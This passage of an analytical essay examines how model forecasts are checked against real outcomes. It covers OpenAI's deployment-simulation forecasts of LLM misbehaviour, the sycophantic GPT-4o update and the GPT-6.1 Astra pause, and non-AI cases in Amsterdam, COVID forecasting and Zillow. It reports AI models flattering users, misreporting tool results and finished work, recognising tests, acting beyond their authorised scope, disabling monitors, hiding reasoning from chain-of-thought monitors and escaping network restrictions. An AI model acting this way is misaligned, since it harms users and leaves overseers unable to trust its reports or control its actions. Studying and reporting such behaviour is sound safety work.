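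*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, covers 75 of the 891 articles they found in a search for trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians established about the patients in that hospital. Those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. Readers of many of these papers therefore can't judge how meaningful the reported AUROC is.

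Evidence about what happens after a model enters service is thinner still. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues screened 628 records and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. Most came from wealthy countries, and few monitored a model in live use. In one that did, a hospital system tracked technical failures and user complaints, and staff changed how images reached the software or replaced the model. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how hospitals withdraw models. They did not search company documents or hospitals' internal reports, so they may have missed unpublished withdrawals.

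These surveys and reviews give no reliable figure for how many hospitals decide in advance what result would stop a model, but the evidence suggests that few do. Neither the Toronto nor the Manchester team set such a rule, although both planned their trials carefully. Many organisations kept the original sepsis model long after its poor results appeared. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* advises hospitals to define in advance how much deterioration should make them consider recalibrating, retraining or temporarily withdrawing a model.

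Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who co-authored the Toronto study and the review of silent trials, leads an international project to write guidelines and wants the trials to become mandatory.

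## Language-model developers: predicted and observed misbehaviour

A hospital eventually learns whether a patient came back after discharge, but nobody records an outcome for most of a chatbot's answers. Developers therefore define a misbehaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search, and estimate how many of every 100,000 answers in real use contain it. Another language model, called a grader, labels the conversations because there are too many for people to read.

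Most misbehaviours are so rare that the grader has to be very accurate. Suppose 10 answers in 100,000 contain a misbehaviour, and the grader catches all of them but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. It will flag about 20 answers, so the measured rate will be about twice the true one. A developer can still compare a forecast with an outcome by using the same grader for both. But a match then shows only that the developer predicted what the grader would flag, and a grader's errors can favour one model over another.

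### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs, ChatGPT supplied them.

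OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update passed. The company tested it on stored questions about mathematics, coding and general chat, and ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. The results were good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not single out sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. The company considered their doubts but launched the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

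The A/B test used real outcomes, but the wrong ones. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. The test then judged the result by the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's first statement, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer test might have helped, but only if it had measured something besides immediate approval.

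By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and complaints that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but the faulty version had been in general use for two days before they acted.

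OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to add a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. These changes give more weight to human judgement, and OpenAI did not publish a score that would automatically stop a launch.

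### Simulating a release before it happens

A sycophancy test can show that a model sometimes flatters people, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to forecast such rates. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
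2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have graders label every answer for each listed misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast, and the graders' instructions stay fixed from then on.
5. After the release, have the same graders label the new model's answers to real users, and compare the two rates.

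X is the new model and Y is the old one. The forecast, r(X → Y), is the share of X's answers that the graders flag when X continues conversations that users had with Y. The outcome, r(X), is the share of its answers they flag when X talks to its own users.

Because a grader can label answers immediately, the developer can have a forecast before release. But the developer can compare that forecast with real use only after releasing the model. The comparison tests whether the forecasting method should be trusted next time, but it comes too late to stop the current model from reaching its first users.

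Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. They tracked 20 misbehaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's programming tool and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not apply to those cases.

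The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. The outcomes came from 12 to 26 March, but the researchers first looked at them on 21 April. They therefore made the main forecasts after deployment but without knowledge of the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls these forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

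### Predicting whether a misbehaviour will increase

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One, which OpenAI already used in launch decisions, tests each model on hard prompts, mostly real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumes that each model will misbehave at the same rates as the previous one.

A developer first wants to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the harmful-content categories for which hard prompts exist, the simulation predicted the right direction for 92% of misbehaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, while the hard prompts did so for 54%. Across all tracked categories with a change that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

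The simulation's 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and the hard prompts' 54% is 7 out of 13. Only four of the 13 concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where every model scored perfectly, so the test could not show any change. Prompts hard enough to make some models fail might have predicted better.

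The 1.5-fold condition also makes the simulation look more useful for decisions than it is, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much. In all 27 comparisons with hard prompts, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the hard prompts 16 times (59%).

### Predicting the rate itself

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong. This table shows the five misbehaviours that more than doubled, followed by two others, in cases per 100,000 answers:

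| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

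The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied an improvement over GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored both methods by log loss, and the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. Log loss gives the most weight to large errors on common misbehaviours. The simulation's better forecast of false tool results roughly offset its worse forecast of false facts, and without calculator hacking the two averages would have been almost equal.

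Some of the more impressive figures should also be compared with the results of using the previous model's rates as the forecast. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, but much of this is because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. OpenAI also reports that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates were typically wrong by about the same factor, and their worst error was about fivefold, compared with 21-fold for the simulation.

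Although the two methods are equally accurate on average, the simulation is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a new model, because a forecast of no change can never warn that misbehaviour will increase. The simulation correctly predicted that false tool results would triple. It was the more accurate method in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this pattern to a fixed bias in the simulation, which outweighs its benefit when rates barely change.

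The table gives a rough idea of how such a gate might have performed. Suppose OpenAI had blocked any model for which the forecast rate of a misbehaviour was more than double the rate observed in the previous model. The rule would have correctly flagged false tool results and raised no false alarms in the study, but it would have missed the other four misbehaviours that more than doubled.

The comparison of rates with hard prompts was more favourable, but it is weak evidence. The simulation won in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but that figure comes from an analysis the researchers corrected after seeing the outcomes, because they had miscalculated the hard-prompt forecasts. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for false facts, which someone had miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is a good reason to trust the researchers' honesty, but the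 researchers do not treat the p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts registered before the release had not clearly beaten either simpler method (p = 0.13 against hard prompts and p = 0.64 against unchanged rates).

### Errors from the simulation and errors from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives

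forecast / outcome = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, because the model and the simulated setting are the same in both terms. The second measures the effect of the simulated setting, because both terms use the new model's own conversations.

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 20 of 100,000 real answers. In the same number of simulated answers, it occurs 10 times with the new model's conversations and 15 times with the old ones. The simulated setting halves the rate, and the old conversations raise it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is only 25% too low. A forecast can be close even when the simulation has two faults, and fixing one of them may make the next forecast worse.

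For GPT-5.4, the simulated setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Had the setting been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. The image-format fault in Toronto was the same kind of mismatch between the test and live pipelines.

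The traffic error may be harder to remove. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, which could explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably work better.

Recent conversations still can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. All the models in the study belonged to one series, so the results are not evidence that the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. The simulation also stops after a single answer, so it misses how users adapt to a new model over a longer conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

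### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users, which would lead the developer to underestimate the risk. To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model, which classified each record as real use or a test.

The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. The evaluations were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The copies classified only 5.1% of the records from simulated deployments as tests, about the same as for real traffic, because the simulated conversations began with messages that real people had written.

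The researchers also looked at the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to how people might grade or monitor the model in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. The simulated rate was again much closer to the real rate than the test rates were.

These results support using the simulation to avoid recognisable tests, at least for ordinary chat. They don't show how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

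### Agents and simulated tools

Realistic conditions are harder to create for an agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other software. One task can involve hundreds of steps, and each may depend on files or services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

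Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator could look up the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of some online services. It could also run commands that did not need outside systems on the copied code.

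A judge, also a language model, then saw a real and a simulated version of the same piece of work and had to choose the real one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds of adjustments, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

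Simulated tasks became less convincing with a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with GPT-6 Astra in September, gives a figure of 42.6% for a similar test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work, which covered several models.

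### Failures too rare to forecast

A simulation can only find misbehaviour that occurs in its sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if that simulation found no failures, the true rate could be up to 30 times higher than one in ten million, by the rule of three.

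Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one, because the automated search has to detect a pattern. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed the search would detect any pattern that appeared at least ten times. A misbehaviour that affects one answer in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A rarer one could easily go undetected.

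The evidence that the search works comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it. OpenAI could therefore have found it before the release by running the same search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

They suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling, much like the weighting methods used for loan records. That would not help with failures that only a new tool makes possible, since no old conversation would contain them. Developers therefore still need to try deliberately to make a model fail. In one such test, described in the Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises without specifying whether it could use the internet. Astra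 attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. OpenAI found serious misbehaviour in only 0.063% of tasks when it simulated ordinary programming work. Both figures can be right, because the first measures behaviour in a rare and tempting situation and the second measures it in a typical day's work.

### Forecasts in published safety reports

OpenAI now includes forecasts in some of its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 answers would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. The forecasts covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in real use because other safeguards block some bad answers.

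Nobody could properly check those forecasts. In June, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that the simulation had changed too much for GPT-5.5's observed rates to be compared with the predictions. The company said it would prioritise making such checks possible in future. An outcome gate can't work if the measure changes between the forecast and the outcome, so a developer that improves its graders should keep the old ones and run them once more on the released model.

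The June card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But it also predicted that the two models would violate the content rules about equally often on average, so the lower figure is probably due more to the new measurement than to better behaviour.

OpenAI tested one part of the new method. It had GPT-5.5 continue its own users' conversations and compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, which suggests the simulated setting had become quite realistic. The test didn't measure the error caused by a change in traffic or compare any forecast with a later outcome.

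According to the card, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low, decided that the model met its safety standard, and went ahead with a limited release. It did not state a rate that would have stopped the release. The statistical test behind this result was also lenient, because it allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and made no correction for testing several categories.

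OpenAI forecast how Astra would behave inside the company, where staff use its models as programming agents. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 54,218 simulated tasks. A monitoring model flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data or disabling a monitoring system without permission, and flagged Sol 73 times. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra's advantage was about the same.

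Part of that advantage may still come from the monitor, which judged the models by their chain of thought. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details there. If Astra sometimes misbehaved without writing about it, the monitor would have missed some cases that it would have caught with Sol. The card's safety and alignment sections do not compare the June forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol with its later behaviour.

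None of these forecasts blocks a model automatically. OpenAI says the simulation has helped it find blind spots in other tests and has informed its deployment decisions. It expects to rely on the method more as the simulation becomes easier to run. Williams and colleagues likewise describe the forecasts as information for release decisions. They warn against relying too heavily on the method in its current form because its errors are occasionally as large as 21-fold.

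OpenAI also built the models, chose the graders and holds the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. As a partial substitute, the researchers made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats shared by consenting users of older models in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for blocking a release. The researchers encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models.

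### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, before the model had any public outcomes to check. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

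Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations, so it is unclear whether deployment simulation was one of them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

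The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and OpenAI plans to investigate why the model got worse at staying within limits.

OpenAI had launched a GPT-4o update that users liked, despite its testers' doubts. This time it held back a more persistent model because of poor safety results. That decision fits the 2025 launch rules, under which deception can block a release, but the rules may not have been the main reason. Two earlier incidents would have made any company more cautious. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and a few days before the report, OpenAI had paused some work on its most capable models after another agent got around its network restrictions.

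In both cases, people made the decision and had an adequate fallback. OpenAI would have lost little by keeping the old GPT-4o in April 2025, or by keeping GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release only weeks earlier. With fallbacks that good, OpenAI could reasonably stop a model on fairly weak evidence.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably prevented some harm, but nobody can tell how much. The published reports don't give the rate at which the model overstepped its limits, and the tests may have used situations that rarely occur in practice. OpenAI could estimate the rate by simulating a deployment, but it could not check that estimate against real use without releasing the model.

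## Three forecasting systems stopped after their predictions were checked

Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, three older systems were used on real cases before people stopped them: a welfare model in Amsterdam, the case forecasts of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and the home-buying business of the property website Zillow. Their records show how inaccurate the predictions were and, less completely, how much harm occurred before the systems were stopped.

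### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials expected to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. They also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, and they wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall evenly on different groups.

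The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, but this had no consequences for the applicants, so the test was close to a silent trial.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

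These comparisons depend on the measure the city chose, which was the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. For the original model, this was 13.7% among Dutch citizens and 17.7% among others. But when the model flagged a Dutch citizen, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, against 33.3% for others, so Dutch citizens fared worse on that measure. If one group's applications contain errors more often, correcting one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose the first measure because a wrongful investigation is harmful in itself. That measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for flagged applications, and nobody investigates most of the others.

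The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias. They changed the weight of past cases and retrained the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from other people. They did the reverse among the remaining applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register (a government list of public algorithms), the city stated that the model could choose applications for investigation better than staff could.

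In a mid-2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers would have, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were wrongly flagged more often than others.

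The pilot probably produced too many flags because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch citizens imply that the original model caught 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. If it kept those rates on 1,000 live applications, of which 70 deserved investigation, it would flag 31 correctly and about 240 wrongly. The real pilot went better than that, but a threshold that suits people already under suspicion will flag too many ordinary applicants, a problem that raising the threshold would have solved.

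The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but it would be 2.1 standard errors.

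The pilot's design also weakened the comparison with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening. Both accounts may be describing the same process. According to the register entry, an employee was to check each flagged application before a full investigation, which is a human review but not an independent screening of every application. Without that independent screening, the city could not compare the model and caseworkers on the same applications, so it had to compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results.

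Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The city had promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better, but it did not specify in its register entry what result would end the project. In effect, the city stopped because it had not established that the model was fair, even though the evidence of unfairness was uncertain.

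Unlike the first test, the pilot could harm people, because a flag could lead to a real investigation and a delayed payment. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor Pulitzer Center reports how many applicants the city investigated without cause. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The pilot supports her view, but the first Amsterdam test is a partial exception because it found one bias before the model affected anybody.

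The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose errors already affected women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. Some opponents of Smart Check agreed that the old process discriminated but thought the city should not score applicants at all. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

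The city has since planned a pilot to measure bias in its enforcement checks. A draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The letter doesn't mention Smart Check, but random checks would provide outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's developers lacked.

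### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's case forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts every week from universities, companies and government bodies, and combined them into a joint forecast. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led the work and published the results. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. The forecasts covered weekly cases in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to December 2021.

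The teams gave ranges as well as single numbers. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the later count 95% of the time, and the share of counts that it does contain is its coverage. To score the forecasts, Lopez and colleagues also used the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over several intervals. Apart from a constant, the penalty for each interval is

(α / 2) × width of the interval + distance by which the outcome fell outside it

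where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If a team predicts 8,000 to 12,000 cases and 14,000 occur, the penalty is 100 for the width and 2,000 for the miss. A team that predicted 6,000 to 15,000 would pay only 225. Teams therefore gain from narrow intervals only if the counts usually fall inside them.

Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases rose quickly in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. At that level, more than 25 of the 50 states fell outside their intervals in a given week, compared with about two or three expected from accurate intervals. Lopez and colleagues note that cases in early winter 2020 rose faster than forecast.

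Most of the forecasts still scored better than a simple baseline that assumed cases would stay near their latest level. A paired rule would have allowed them, while an absolute rule on coverage would have stopped them during each surge. The same was true of the American banks' risk models in March 2020.

Averaging coverage over the whole period would understate the problem. If coverage is 95% in 40 quiet weeks and 45% in 10 weeks of rapid growth, the average is 85%, but hospitals and officials need forecasts most in those 10 weeks. Because one new variant can push cases up in most states at once, the 9.7 million forecasts are closer to three independent tests, one for each wave. The failure recurred in all three waves, though, so it is hard to attribute to one unusual winter.

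The organisers stopped showing the longer-range case forecasts because too many reported counts had fallen outside the intervals. They continued to publish forecasts of deaths, which are easier to predict because they follow reported cases by several weeks. Teams could still submit case forecasts for scoring, so these forecasts in effect returned to a shadow run. Software calculated the scores, but the organisers decided what to publish, and they acted months after the weakness became clear in the winter of 2020.

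Nobody knows how much harm the forecasts did in the meantime, because their effect can't now be separated from that of other information. A hospital that relied on a narrow forecast range might have postponed too few operations, but it would also have had its own admissions figures and local news.

After the case forecasts were withdrawn, officials had to rely on other information. Lopez and colleagues advise users of such forecasts to consult a broad set of indicators, and they call for more real-time data and a better account of forecast uncertainty. The CDC's later hubs for COVID-19 and influenza mainly collect forecasts of hospital admissions, which depend less on how many people get tested and matter more directly for planning beds and staff. Teams still submit intervals, and the organisers still compare them with outcomes and a baseline. Changing the target made the forecasts more useful,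 but they can still miss a sudden surge.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, did light repairs and tried to resell the houses within a few months. Each offer depended on a forecast of the resale price. Zillow aimed to come within two percentage points of breaking even on each home and to make its money from volume and from services such as mortgages.

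In its November 2021 letter to shareholders, Zillow reported a 5.76% gain on homes for the second quarter and said it expected a loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth. The gain was also well outside the two-point range. Prices had risen faster than Zillow forecast, so the unusually large gain came partly from forecasting error, but managers are less likely to investigate a profit than a loss. A gate that tested for errors in both directions might have raised an alarm months before the losses appeared.

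Zillow instead expanded, buying 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, so it was buying more homes before it knew what most of its summer purchases would sell for. At the end of September it owned about 9,800 homes, and it wrote down their value by $304 million, or about $31,000 each, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back.

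In mid-October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new home-purchase contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The home-buying segment lost about $881 million before tax that year.

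Barton attributes the closure to a failure of forecasting. The pandemic had briefly frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at a record rate, and Zillow's errors were large in both directions. A business that holds thousands of homes for months can't survive errors of that size unless it has a lot of spare capital. On this reading, Zillow was overconfident about its forecasts and was right to stop once it saw how wrong they could be.

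On the other reading, managers were more to blame. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had fallen behind its targets for buying homes, raised its offers to win more sellers, and limited its pricing staff's power to lower those offers. If so, even a good forecast could have led to losses, because the company was choosing to pay more than the forecast justified. Opendoor, a larger competitor, kept buying homes through the same months without a comparable write-down.

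Opendoor's record only partly supports the second reading. A year later, after interest rates had risen sharply, Opendoor wrote down its own homes by more than $500 million. The business was exposed to sudden price changes whoever ran it, although Zillow's decisions probably made its losses larger and earlier. Zillow's losses combine the model's errors with the managers' errors, and separating them would require comparing the model's original forecast for each home, before managers changed the offer, with its sale price. Zillow could have limited its losses from either by buying fewer homes until more of the earlier ones had sold.

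### The three cases compared

| | Smart Check | COVID-19 case forecasts | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Fewer, better and fairer investigations | 95% intervals that contain 95% of counts | Returns within two points of breaking even |
| Outcome | More flags, hardly more accurate; bias reversed | Coverage below 50% in surges | From a 5.76% gain to an expected 5–7% loss |
| How people found the gap | Live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications | Routine scoring against reported cases | Resale prices and new estimates |
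| Who stopped it | A city official | The Hub's organisers | Company leadership |
| Harm first | Some wrongful flags; number not reported | Unknown | $304 million write-down; about a quarter of staff |

People decided to stop each system, and none of the three had a published rule for when to stop it. All of them had something else to rely on. Amsterdam still had caseworkers, health officials had other data, and Zillow had its profitable advertising business.

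The size of the harm depended mainly on how many decisions people made before the outcomes arrived. Amsterdam first tested its model without consequences and then ran a short pilot, whereas Zillow more than doubled its purchases while waiting. The outcomes may have mattered less to the decisions to stop than the table suggests. Groot Wassink had political reasons to avoid another welfare scandal, and Zillow's losses might have forced it to close its home-buying programme even if nobody had examined the forecasts.

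### Why such cases are a biased sample

These cases are well known partly because the organisations could not easily hide them, or did not try. Zillow is publicly traded, so it had to report the write-down. The Hub kept its forecasts public. Amsterdam answered a records request at once, whereas Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. A private company that drops a model after a poor shadow run has little reason to announce it.

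Automatic gates are especially likely to be missing from such a collection. Suppose software blocks 90 faulty models before release, and people withdraw another 10 after release. If one in 100 of the blocks and half of the withdrawals are reported publicly, a reader will hear of about one automatic block and five human decisions. The reader may conclude that automatic gates seldom stop anything, although they stopped 90% of the faulty models. Even Google's account of the automatic checks at Google Play doesn't give the number of models they blocked.

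Wrongly blocking a system leaves even less evidence. If another year's work would have made Smart Check fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers, nobody will find out, and the caseworkers' errors will continue to affect applicants.

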